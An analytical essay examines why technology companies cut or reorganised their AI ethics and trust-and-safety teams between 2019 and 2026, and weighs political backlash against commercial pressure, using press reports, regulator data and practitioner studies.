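Google's Ethical AI team had about a dozen members in 2020, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). Its leaders were Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it in 2017, and Timnit Gebru, known for research showing that face analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. In autumn 2020, they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They warned that the models use a great deal of energy, learn from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and can mislead readers with fluent text, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

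In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a handover. She also emailed an internal list for women and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, saying parts of the email to the women's list were unfit for a manager. Google says Gebru resigned, but Gebru says Google fired her.

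Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, defended the decision in an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Few researchers found the second reason convincing. The draft had 128 references, and missing citations normally lead to a revision. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

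Simonite could not find out who had decided to block it. One employee told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with responsible AI teams that worked more closely with Google's product groups.

Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google suspended her in January 2021, and the employees' union said it was concerned about retaliation, Kahn reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021). Google fired her on 19 February. The company accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be partly true,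 since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against an employee it wants to remove.

Gebru's departure from Google seems a poor example of the backlash against "woke" AI, even though much of the dispute concerned race and gender. Dean urged staff to continue their diversity work, and Google soon began to judge executives partly on diversity goals. The politicians who got involved were nine Democrats in Congress, who wrote to Google's chief executive to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Gebru and her defenders "deranged activists", according to the Daily Dot, but only after she had left.

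The departures are consistent with an internal dispute in which commercial interests were at stake. Google kept the team and combined it with others under Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive. The company said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. But the team had lost both its leaders, and Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported them, left for Apple.

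### Meta's two teams

Meta had a Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in all kinds of new products, and a separate Responsible AI team, which worked on the company's algorithms.

Political pressure had affected the Responsible AI team years before Meta broke it up. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), as summarised in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, reports that the team concentrated on bias instead of disinformation and polarisation after conservative politicians complained in 2018. Executives at the company, then called Facebook, took "fairness" to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. According to WGBH's *Facebook could have made itself less toxic* (2021), a former researcher told Hao that executives had once blocked a detector of medical misinformation for this reason. In an interview with Numlock News,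 Hao said the company also worked on bias because the government was already suing it over discrimination.

Meta closed the Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018, and it had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that most would get other roles at the company, but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reported that Meta said it still supported the team's goals but preferred separate teams for specific issues. The company had a strong financial motive. It had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in July that many teams would shrink.

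Meta's Responsible AI team declined more gradually. In 2022, Meta began to spread the team's members among product groups. It also merged the team with another that worked on social impact, and then cut staff. About 25 people remained by October 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider. An employee said the work had become making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites the same reporting for the description "shell of a team" and for complaints that the team had little autonomy.

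On 18 November 2023, Meta announced that it was splitting up the remaining members of its Responsible AI team. Most would join its generative AI group, and some would work on AI infrastructure. The company wanted them closer to the development of its main products, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023).

No public evidence shows that Marc Andreessen, a Meta director, influenced the company's decision to close the team, though he may have favoured it in private. His manifesto had appeared a month earlier, which makes a political motive easier to suspect here than in any other closure before 2024. But Meta had begun to break up the team the year before, and it was trying to catch up with Microsoft and Google in generative AI.

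### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. They turned the company's general AI principles into practical advice for people designing products. In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven, mostly by transferring people to other departments. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the cut at a meeting by saying that the pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to put OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands was "very very high", according to a recording obtained by Platformer. He refused an employee's request to reconsider but promised that the team would survive. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that the team was being eliminated.

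The recording is the best evidence of motive in any of these cases. Montgomery was speaking privately and had little reason to invent an explanation that made his superiors look hasty. But he also told the staff that they couldn't see everything he could, so there may have been other reasons. Microsoft made the larger cut before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the rush that followed the release can't explain it, but Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's models and was already hurrying to use them.

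Employees objected because of the risks. Before the closure, they had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which was built on an OpenAI model, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. They suggested blocking artists' names from requests. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while the company says it changed the tool before the launch to address their concerns. Nobody in Platformer's account mentions complaints from politicians.

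Microsoft closed a team that worked directly on products and could ask for changes before a launch, but it kept its Office of Responsible AI. Executives who feared looking "woke" would have had at least as much reason to close that office. The choice of team is therefore more consistent with competitive pressure than with political pressure.

Amazon closed the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, later in March 2023. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, does not give the unit's size or a reason for the closure, and Amazon did not immediately respond to his questions. The closure came amid wider layoffs in the industry, but this is too little information to say why Amazon chose this unit.

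Former insiders who criticised the cuts that spring blamed commercial priorities. Josh Simons, who had researched AI ethics at Facebook, said the closures left algorithms "at the mercy of advertising imperatives", Information Age reported.

### Google before and after the Gemini dispute

Google reorganised its safety work several times in early 2024. At the end of January, Wired reported that the company was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, about 30 people who checked projects against Google's AI principles. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, had left her post that month. Google said that about 90% of the staff were moving to trust and safety and that the rest would stay where they were. Gemini's image feature had not yet launched, so the later outcry over its pictures can't have caused the split.

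On 1 March 2024, about a week after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, Bloomberg reported that the company was eliminating fewer than ten jobs in a trust and safety group of about 250. Google had been laying off people in several departments since January, and other trust and safety staff were working long hours to fix Gemini's problems. A cut of less than 4% does not suggest that Google was punishing the group for the images.

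In April, Sundar Pichai announced that responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to DeepMind, which builds Gemini, to be closer to the models. The dispute is more likely to have influenced this change than the other two, because Pichai had promised "structural changes" in response to it. But he announced the move as part of a larger plan to bring together the people who build models, which Google may have wanted anyway. The move also gave the teams better access to the product that had failed.

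### Did ethics teams lose more than other staff?

Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Bove. A fair comparison of cuts to ethics staff with these wider layoffs would need the number of ethics workers before and after, but companies published few such figures.

| Team | Date of change | Size before | What happened to the staff | Political attack beforehand |
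|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google advisory council | April 2019 | 8 outside members | Council dissolved | Employees' petition against James |
| Google Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | About 12 | Both leaders left; team merged with others | None known |
| Meta Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About 24 | Most reassigned | None known |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 in 2020 | About 7 left in October, none in March | None known on the team |
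| Twitch ethical AI | March 2023 | Unknown | Laid off | None known |
| Meta Responsible AI | November 2023 | About 25 | Moved to other AI groups | Andreessen's manifesto, which did not name the team |
| Google Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | About 30 | About 90% moved to trust and safety | None known |
| Google trust and safety group | March 2024 | About 250 | Fewer than 10 jobs cut | Gemini dispute |

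Microsoft's layoffs in early 2023 eliminated all of the roughly seven positions remaining on its ethics and society team. The layoffs affected about 5% of the company's workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. Microsoft told Fortune that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics. If that means at least 200 people, and Microsoft cut no others among them, it lost at most 3.5% of its ethics staff, a smaller share than in the company as a whole. However, Microsoft did not say how it arrived at "hundreds", and the figure may include people who spend little of their time on the subject.

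Meta's figures are also inconclusive. The company cut 13% of its workforce in 2022, which would be about three people on the 24-person Responsible Innovation team. Meta said that most of the team stayed, which could mean anywhere from 13 to 23 people. If four or more left the company, the team lost a larger share of its staff than Meta did overall.

Information Age reported, citing a person with inside knowledge, that the 12,000 jobs Google cut in 2023 included ethical AI staff. Google said it could not give the proportion. It also told Fortune that claims of cuts to its responsible AI teams were "inaccurate" and that it was still investing in them.

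Press coverage makes it harder to compare closures of ethics teams with those of other teams, because reporters have more reason to write about an ethics team that closes than about one that survives. They also rarely report the closure of other small teams that earn no revenue, such as internal training or market research. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether ethics teams were more likely to close than other small, central teams.

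According to reports, Meta and Microsoft both broke up central teams and moved many of the members into product groups. A transferred employee keeps a job but may report to a manager whose success depends on launching the product. The companies presented this as a better way to organise the same work, and it could be, because an adviser inside a product group hears about problems earlier. The companies did not publish what the transferred staff were doing a year later.

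### Politics before 2025

Political pressure that predates the federal campaign of 2025 could also have affected these teams. In February 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, newly under Republican control, subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about contacts with the government over content moderation. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team less than three weeks later, and the cut at Twitch followed that month. However, Microsoft had already removed most of its team in October 2022, before Republicans won the House, and the subpoenas concerned moderation rather than the design of AI products. Both facts weaken the case that the company was trying to avoid trouble with Congress, though the dates alone would fit that explanation.

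Political pressure in 2023 also came from people who wanted more safety work. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that autumn, and European lawmakers were negotiating the EU's AI Act. Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team within weeks of Biden's order. Companies were evidently willing to break up such teams even when the White House favoured their work, so a similar closure in 2025 is not by itself evidence of the backlash. To count as evidence, closures would have to come faster than before, or affect politically exposed teams more than comparable ones.

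Ethics teams' weak standing inside their companies explains more of the early cases. Before most of the closures, the public policy scholar Ben Green argued in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) that corporate technology ethics was "toothless" and served companies' existing incentives. He thought companies used the language of ethics to calm critics and resist regulation without changing much. If he is right, an ethics team has little protection once following its advice would cost the company money.

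*Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog by a security specialist who had worked at Microsoft, offers a less cynical explanation. His theory is that software engineers organise their work around bugs and tickets that somebody can complete, and advice to stop and reflect doesn't fit that routine. Google's Ethical AI team is a partial counterexample. Mitchell and her colleagues invented "model cards", short documents that describe where an AI model works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team had given engineers something practical to use, but that did not protect its leaders when their research criticised a technology that mattered to Google's business.

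The dispute over their paper also complicates Green's argument. Mitchell had told executives that publishing it would support Google's case that it could police itself. Green says companies want this kind of benefit from ethics work, but Google gave it up to keep its name off the paper.

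## Company statements that tie staffing to politics

Companies usually explain cuts to safety teams by citing products, costs or structure, as Microsoft, Google and Meta all did before 2025. But Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have publicly given political reasons for decisions about safety staff at companies they control, Zuckerberg at Meta in January 2025 and Musk at X (formerly Twitter) in September 2023.

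### Meta's announcement of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would end its outside fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It would rely instead on Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. The company would also lift some restrictions on topics like immigration and gender, according to The Texas Tribune's *Meta to move content moderators to Texas* (2025). Meta would move its trust and safety teams out of California and do its US content review in Texas. Zuckerberg said the move would help the company build trust by working "in places where there is less concern about the bias of our teams", according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press.

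Zuckerberg accused the fact-checkers of political bias, but he said he was moving Meta's own teams because other people worried about their bias. He was therefore presenting the move as a response to critics, which makes it the clearest public link between the backlash and a large company's decision about safety staff. In the same video, he promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that he accused of pushing American companies to censor more. Meta wanted Trump's help, so Zuckerberg had a reason to describe the company's decisions in terms Trump would like.

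Trump had repeatedly accused Zuckerberg of election interference after 2020 and threatened to send him to prison, according to PolitiFact. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding directly to those threats, Trump said "Probably, yeah". Trump could only guess at Zuckerberg's motives, and the answer made him look powerful. The threats are better evidence than his answer, because he made them publicly before Meta changed course.

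A change in Meta's leadership also suggests a political motive. A week before the video, Joel Kaplan, a Republican operative and longtime Meta executive, replaced Nick Clegg as the company's head of public policy, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Giving a senior job to someone the new administration would trust is a bigger commitment than releasing a video.

The end of fact-checking did not directly remove any of Meta's own safety staff, because the fact-checkers worked for outside organisations such as PolitiFact, which joined when the programme began in December 2016. They also had less power than Zuckerberg's complaint implied. PolitiFact, which had an interest in defending the programme, pointed out that Meta had always decided the programme's scope and had exempted politicians' speech.

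### How many people moved to Texas

Meta did not say how many employees would have to relocate, according to the Free Speech Center. Platformer noted that the company had always had moderation teams in Texas, and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set its policies. Moving the moderators would therefore not change the rules, and could affect only cases that require a moderator's judgment.

Later that month Wired reported that, according to Meta staff, few employees would have to move to Texas. King White, a consultant who has helped content moderation teams find locations but was not directly involved with Meta, also doubted that employees in Texas would do the review work. He told CoStar News that Meta might move executives and software engineers there and leave the reviewing to AI or to large call centres overseas.

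The Almanac (2026), a local newspaper that covers Meta's home town of Menlo Park, reported in June that Meta had relocated its US trust and safety team to Texas, but didn't say how many people moved. The two reports can both be right, because a team can officially move even if few of its members have to. There is no public count of how many people moved, resigned instead or stayed in California. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the move worked as a hidden staff cut, since some employees quit when told to relocate.

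Meta's workforce in Menlo Park had also been shrinking for years before the video, from about 18,500 employees in 2020–21 to 12,159 in 2023–24, according to the Almanac. The company may have had ordinary reasons to put more of its staff elsewhere.

Meta gave no political reason for much larger cuts in 2026. In March it announced that more advanced AI systems would moderate its platforms. In May, shortly before a round of layoffs, its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, told staff that 7,000 of them would move to AI-related jobs. She promised a "flatter" company with smaller, more productive teams, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

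Employees told the Guardian that the layoffs had severely affected the people who review content. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), a greater loss than Harrison Dupré reported from the same Guardian article. One employee tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

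Zuckerberg gave political reasons for a decision that apparently moved few employees. Meta cited productivity for the decision that left far fewer people reviewing content. The first decision may have made the second easier, because a company with fewer rules needs fewer people to enforce them, but the employees who spoke to the Guardian complained about automation.

### The DEI team and Robby Starbuck

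On 10 January 2025, three days after the video, Meta told employees that it would no longer have a diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) team. In its memo, which appears in full in Axios' *Read: Meta's memo to employees rolling back DEI programs* (2025), the company explained that the "legal and policy landscape" around DEI was changing and that the term had become "charged". It also ended its efforts to buy from diverse-owned suppliers and dropped its "Diverse Slate Approach", which required managers to consider candidates from under-represented groups. Maxine Williams, who had led the DEI work, received a new role in accessibility and engagement.

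The memo is Meta's most direct statement that outside events led it to close a team, but that team handled hiring and staff training, not AI model testing. The company also cited recent Supreme Court decisions. Fear of discrimination lawsuits might lead a company to drop a hiring rule under any president, so Meta's stated reasons involve legal caution as well as politics. Axios interpreted the changes as a sign that Meta's approach to the incoming administration was more than posturing.

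Roy Austin, who had run Meta's civil rights team since 2021, announced his departure the same day, according to The Verge Today's *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*. He wrote that members of his team would continue their work in different parts of the company. Meta had broken up its ethics teams in much the same way in 2022 and 2023 without giving a political reason, so spreading a team across the company is, on its own, weak evidence of a political motive.

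In August 2025 Meta agreed to take advice on AI bias from Robby Starbuck, an activist who had pressed companies to drop their DEI programmes. Tractor Supply, John Deere and Harley-Davidson had done so after his campaigns, according to The Verge Today. Starbuck had sued Meta in April because its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, as Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. The settlement made him a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team, to help reduce political bias and invented facts in the chatbot's answers, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

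Meta settled the month after Trump's order against "woke" AI, but Starbuck had sued three months before the order. Meta also had a nonpolitical reason to settle, since falsely connecting a person with a riot is a serious error whatever that person's politics. Only the advisory role looks political, because a payment and a correction could have compensated Starbuck for the damage to his reputation without giving a campaigner some say in how the product handles politics. Starbuck declined to say whether Meta paid him.

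The false claim about Starbuck does not by itself show political bias, because chatbots make false claims about people of all political views. To find out whether Meta's chatbot treated conservatives worse, testers would have to ask it the same questions about comparable activists on the left and compare the errors. Nobody is known to have lost a job because of the settlement. If it affected staffing at all, it did so by adding an outside adviser on ideological bias. Facebook's executives had already pressed their Responsible AI team to address that subject after conservatives complained in 2018.

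### Twitter's layoffs under Musk

Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022. A week later he laid off about half of its 7,500 employees and wrote that he had no choice when the company was "losing over $4M/day", according to Fortune (2022). The Independent's *Elon Musk* reported that Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, said the layoffs had affected only about 15% of his organisation, and front-line moderators least of all. Roth was trying to reassure users and advertisers, so his figure may be unreliable. But if it is roughly right, Musk's first round of cuts spared moderators more than other staff, which would be odd if he mainly wanted to remove people he considered censors.

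The machine learning ethics team fared worse. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs. The team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had run a contest that invited outsiders to find bias in one of the company's algorithms. Chowdhury later explained why the team had feared the takeover, saying that many people misunderstood ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023). She did not attribute those words to Musk. An owner short of money might also cut a research team before the people who remove illegal posts every day.

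In January 2023 Twitter cut at least a dozen more trust and safety jobs in Dublin and Singapore, including roles in misinformation policy, appeals and state media, as Wagner (2023) reported in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*. Ella Irwin, who had succeeded Roth, denied that the company had targeted some of those areas. She said it made more sense to put certain teams under one leader, and that some of the eliminated roles had too little "volume" of work. She added that Twitter was hiring more people for appeals.

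The best figures on the cuts come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In June 2023 it used its legal powers to demand staffing numbers from the company, and it published some of them in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
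| Trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter lost 30% of all its trust and safety staff, but four-fifths of the engineers who worked on trust and safety. About two-thirds of the company's whole workforce had left by January 2023, according to Wagner, so safety engineers and public policy staff left at a higher rate than employees overall, and employed moderators at a lower rate. Cost could explain much of this pattern, because engineers are expensive and contract moderators are comparatively cheap.

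These figures are more reliable than a press statement because the company had a legal duty to answer. However, eSafety found that the response did not comply with its notice, although the company later supplied some of the missing information. The categories also overlap in unclear ways. In the Asia-Pacific region, for example, the company counted 111 trust and safety staff but more than 2,000 moderators, so subtracting one category from another could give a meaningless result.

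After the takeover, Twitter's median time to respond to a user's report of hateful conduct rose by 20% for tweets and 75% for direct messages. But the share of these reports it judged valid went from 0.86% to 0.75%, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how Twitter treated them. Twitter's application of its hateful conduct rules may have changed less than its staffing did.

Musk also broke a promise about outside advice. On 28 October 2022 he announced a moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" that would meet before any major content decision. In December Twitter disbanded its existing Trust and Safety Council. The company confirmed to eSafety that it had not replaced that council with another body of outside experts on user safety.

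### The attacks on Yoel Roth

Musk publicly praised Roth before Roth resigned in November 2022 (Fortune, 2022). Musk then began to criticise him and gave internal company messages to journalists, including Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss, who published them as the "Twitter Files". By mid-December, threats had driven Roth from his home, according to a CNN report carried by The Advocate (2022). In February 2023, Roth told a House committee about a wave of homophobic and antisemitic threats that had forced him to sell the house (Bove, *Twitter's ex-safety chief says he got a 'wave of homophobic and antisemitic threats'*, 2023).

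Former Twitter executives admitted to the same committee that the company had been wrong to block a news story about Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, in 2020. Critics of Twitter's moderation therefore had a legitimate complaint, but the company's mistake does not justify threats against one of its former employees.

The attacks came after Roth had resigned, so they can't explain why Twitter lost him. They could have affected other people by making similar jobs less attractive, at Twitter and elsewhere. They also make it harder to tell what caused staffing changes, because Musk, who owned the company, was leading the attacks and also decided whom to employ. At most companies, a political campaign has to influence executives from outside before it can affect staffing.

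### The election team

In September 2023 The Information reported that X had laid off election integrity staff, who worked to counter disinformation and interference in elections. Elon Musk, X's owner, replied on the platform that the team "was undermining election integrity" and added, "Yeah, they're gone", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk announces termination of 'Election Integrity Team'*.

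The same day, X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, contradicted his claim that the team was gone, telling a conference that X had a "robust and growing team" working on election integrity. She had also told the Financial Times that the company was expanding its safety and election teams around the world, according to Peers in *Linda Yaccarino May Have the Toughest CEO Job*. A letter from Members of Congress (2023) cited reports that X had laid off half of the team.

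Musk may have been trying mainly to please his followers, many of whom distrusted moderators, and Yaccarino to please the advertisers she had to reassure as she tried to make X profitable. If the reports cited in the letter were right, Musk seems to have exaggerated the size of the cut. His hostility to the team was probably sincere, since expressing it gained him nothing from regulators.

### Conviction, cost and outside pressure

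Musk did need to save money. He had financed the purchase partly with almost $13 billion of debt, which cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest, according to Wagner. A loss of $4 million a day also comes to about $1.5 billion a year. These figures are not full accounts, but they suggest that much of the financial emergency came from how Musk bought the company. An apolitical buyer with the same debt would have owed the same interest and would probably have laid off many people too.

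Musk's convictions probably influenced which teams he cut and how he talked about them. Cost does not explain why he described the election team as he did, or why he turned on Roth after Roth had left. His convictions may also have worsened the company's finances. Musk blamed a "massive drop in revenue" on activist groups that were pressing advertisers to leave, according to Barbados Today. He insisted that Twitter had not changed its moderation, exchange4media reported in *Have no choice when Twitter is losing over $4M a day* (2022). If advertisers left because they expected him to loosen the rules anyway, his opinions reduced revenue and so increased the pressure to cut staff.

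Pressure from outside Twitter mostly favoured more moderation. Advertisers wanted it, and President Biden criticised the takeover. Two days before Musk confirmed that the election team was gone, the EU's digital chief had named X as the platform with the most falsehoods, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Musk ousts X team curbing election disinformation*. The House committee that questioned Roth in February 2023 objected to moderation, but Twitter had already lost most of its staff by then. Musk was resisting much of the outside pressure, so Twitter is poor evidence that political attacks can force an unwilling company to cut its safety teams.

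Most likely, the layoffs as a whole would not have happened without the debt, and Musk's convictions contributed to the cuts to particular teams. His convictions may have been the deciding factor in cutting the election team. The reason for cutting the ethics team is harder to judge, because either motive would have made it one of the first candidates.

### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Trump was about to take office, so Zuckerberg would have gained by giving a political reason for the move to Texas even if he mainly wanted to save money or hardly anyone was going to move.

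X's plans for Texas involved both cost and politics. In 2023 the company planned an in-house moderation centre in the San Francisco area, where it could recruit speakers of many languages. Musk preferred Austin because it was cheaper, as Robison (2024) reported in *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X*. In July 2024 he said he would move X's headquarters to Austin as well, citing a California law about what schools tell parents when a child changes gender identity. Two months later X had not formally announced a required move to Texas, according to Fortune (2024). Meta may also have expected Texas to be cheaper. If so, the complaints about bias gave it political cover for a change it wanted for financial reasons.

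The moderation centre also shows how far a company's actions can differ from its announcements. X first planned a team of 500 but had cut the number to 100 when it announced the centre in January 2024, days before Yaccarino was due to testify to senators about children's safety. Robison found about a dozen recruits on LinkedIn, although some staff may not have been listed there. Counting the announcement as 100 new safety jobs would have been wrong at the time, and treating Zuckerberg's video as the departure of all of Meta's Californian moderators could also have been wrong.

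Commercial explanations are no more trustworthy than political ones, because a company can use them to avoid blame for a political decision. Outsiders can't tell whether Irwin's reasons for the January 2023 cuts were the whole truth or a polite version of Musk's opinions. Political motives may therefore be more common than public statements suggest, even if some executives exaggerate them.

Zuckerberg and Musk also have unusually firm control of their companies, so they can say things that might get other chief executives fired. Their openness is a poor guide to how often politics influences decisions at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Statements are more convincing when a company backs them with decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, or when the speaker has something to lose, like the Microsoft executive who privately blamed pressure from above for shrinking an ethics team.

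Meta has since changed its political staff. *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta* (Newton, 2026) reports that Kaplan left in October 2026 after playing a leading role in moving the company to the right. *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, Meta had hired several executives with ties to leading figures in both parties. The timing suggests that Meta was preparing for a change of power in Congress. If so, the political reason Zuckerberg gave in January 2025 may have reflected who was about to take office more than a lasting view about where moderators should work.

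## What ethics and safety workers report in interviews and surveys

Executives can gain by giving reasons for staffing cuts that please politicians or investors. Ethics and safety workers have less to gain from this, but they rarely attend the meetings where leaders decide on cuts. They do know well how managers treat their work day to day. Most of the studies described here use data from before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so they mainly show how weak these teams already were.

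### Weak teams before the federal campaign

Besides their 25 interviews, Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Their study came out in June 2023, 19 months before Trump's return to office.

The interviewees complained mainly that they lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, so an ethics worker who wanted to replace a faulty dataset sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for a new one. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. "Morgan" (a pseudonym), a former ethics worker at a large company, said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

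"Siva", a director at a large company who worked outside ethics, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He called the company "well-managed" and said ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but a team that product managers don't know about will have few defenders when a company cuts costs.

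Ethics workers also struggled to express their work in numbers. Engineers given a fairness testing tool would ask what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. "James", an intern, had to look for proof that slowing a product down to prevent harm would save the company more money than it cost, but he never saw any while he was there.

Without formal authority, these workers relied on personal relationships. "Dave", who worked in trust and safety, found out who had influence on a team before presenting results to it. Reorganisations broke up these relationships and scattered knowledge of what earlier teams had tried. James thought managers rearranged staff the same way they constantly tested small changes to their products. A reorganisation could therefore undo ethics work even if nobody lost a job or wanted the work to stop.

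Trust and safety staff described similar conditions. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops with 33 people from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations, some of whom had been moderators. They said that company leaders were reluctant to invest in user safety and put growth first, and they described chronic burnout and frequent turnover. The workshops took place in June and July 2022, so these complaints can't be a reaction to Elon Musk's layoffs at Twitter or Meta's move to Texas, both of which Blackwell discusses in the introduction but which happened later.

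Many of Blackwell's participants thought that neutral moderation was impossible and that platforms should choose their values openly. Some said existing rules favoured white or Western users. Their main complaint was that companies did not run moderation the way these workers wanted, so their opinions are poor evidence of how platforms treated conservatives. Conservative critics could still cite these opinions as evidence that moderators bring politics to their work. The group may also not be typical of the profession, because Blackwell, who has worked at Meta and Twitter, began by inviting industry staff she already knew.

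### The personal risk of speaking up

Several people told Ali and colleagues that objecting to a product could damage their careers. "Sam" said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company but left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a serious problem came up around a launch, and he saw no protections for himself in that position.

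"Ayesha", a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most committed to ethics work often belonged to marginalised groups. She felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening. Some responses she got in professional settings reminded her of "white supremacist" threads on Reddit. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a sign of the risk.

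Ayesha's account shows that some ethics workers faced partly political hostility before the federal campaign. It came from people in their profession, not from officials or an organised movement, so it is not backlash in the sense used here. An interviewer who heard the same story in 2026 could easily mistake it for an effect of the campaign.

The work depended so much on individuals that a company could lose much of it when one respected employee left, even though its headcount would fall by only one.

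### More routine, but still short of staff

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two included controlled experiments.

Fairness testing is an example of how the work became more professional. In the earlier studies, it was often done by a concerned developer alone or by a company after public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 on describe regular procedures, and some teams now look for possible bias while still defining the problem a model should solve. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

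Much of the evidence for this trend compares different people in different years, so some of the change may come from who took part. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI less support than building and launching products. Teams were understaffed, and jobs in design, user research and policy were often insecure. Staff burned out because they took on work outside their own jobs. Procedures can still have become more routine, because a company can require a fairness test without giving its staff enough time to do it properly. Some practitioners feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

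The review describes obstacles such as short deadlines, small budgets, poor training and reluctant leaders, but not layoffs or political attacks. This is only weak evidence that politics didn't matter. The search for studies ended seven months after Trump's return to office and covered only peer-reviewed papers, which usually take months to publish. Most of the interviews must therefore predate the federal campaign.

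The reviewers also have a stake in the subject, since five work at Microsoft and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. They might be inclined to emphasise progress, although they give the shortage of staff just as much attention.

They also found that practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to persuade leaders to pay for responsible AI work, which suggests that politics can affect staffing indirectly. If leaders stop expecting federal rules on discrimination by AI, ethics teams lose one of their best arguments, even if nobody attacks them. This is an inference from conditions before 2025, and teams at international companies can still make a similar argument based on European law.

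### Two surveys from before Trump's return

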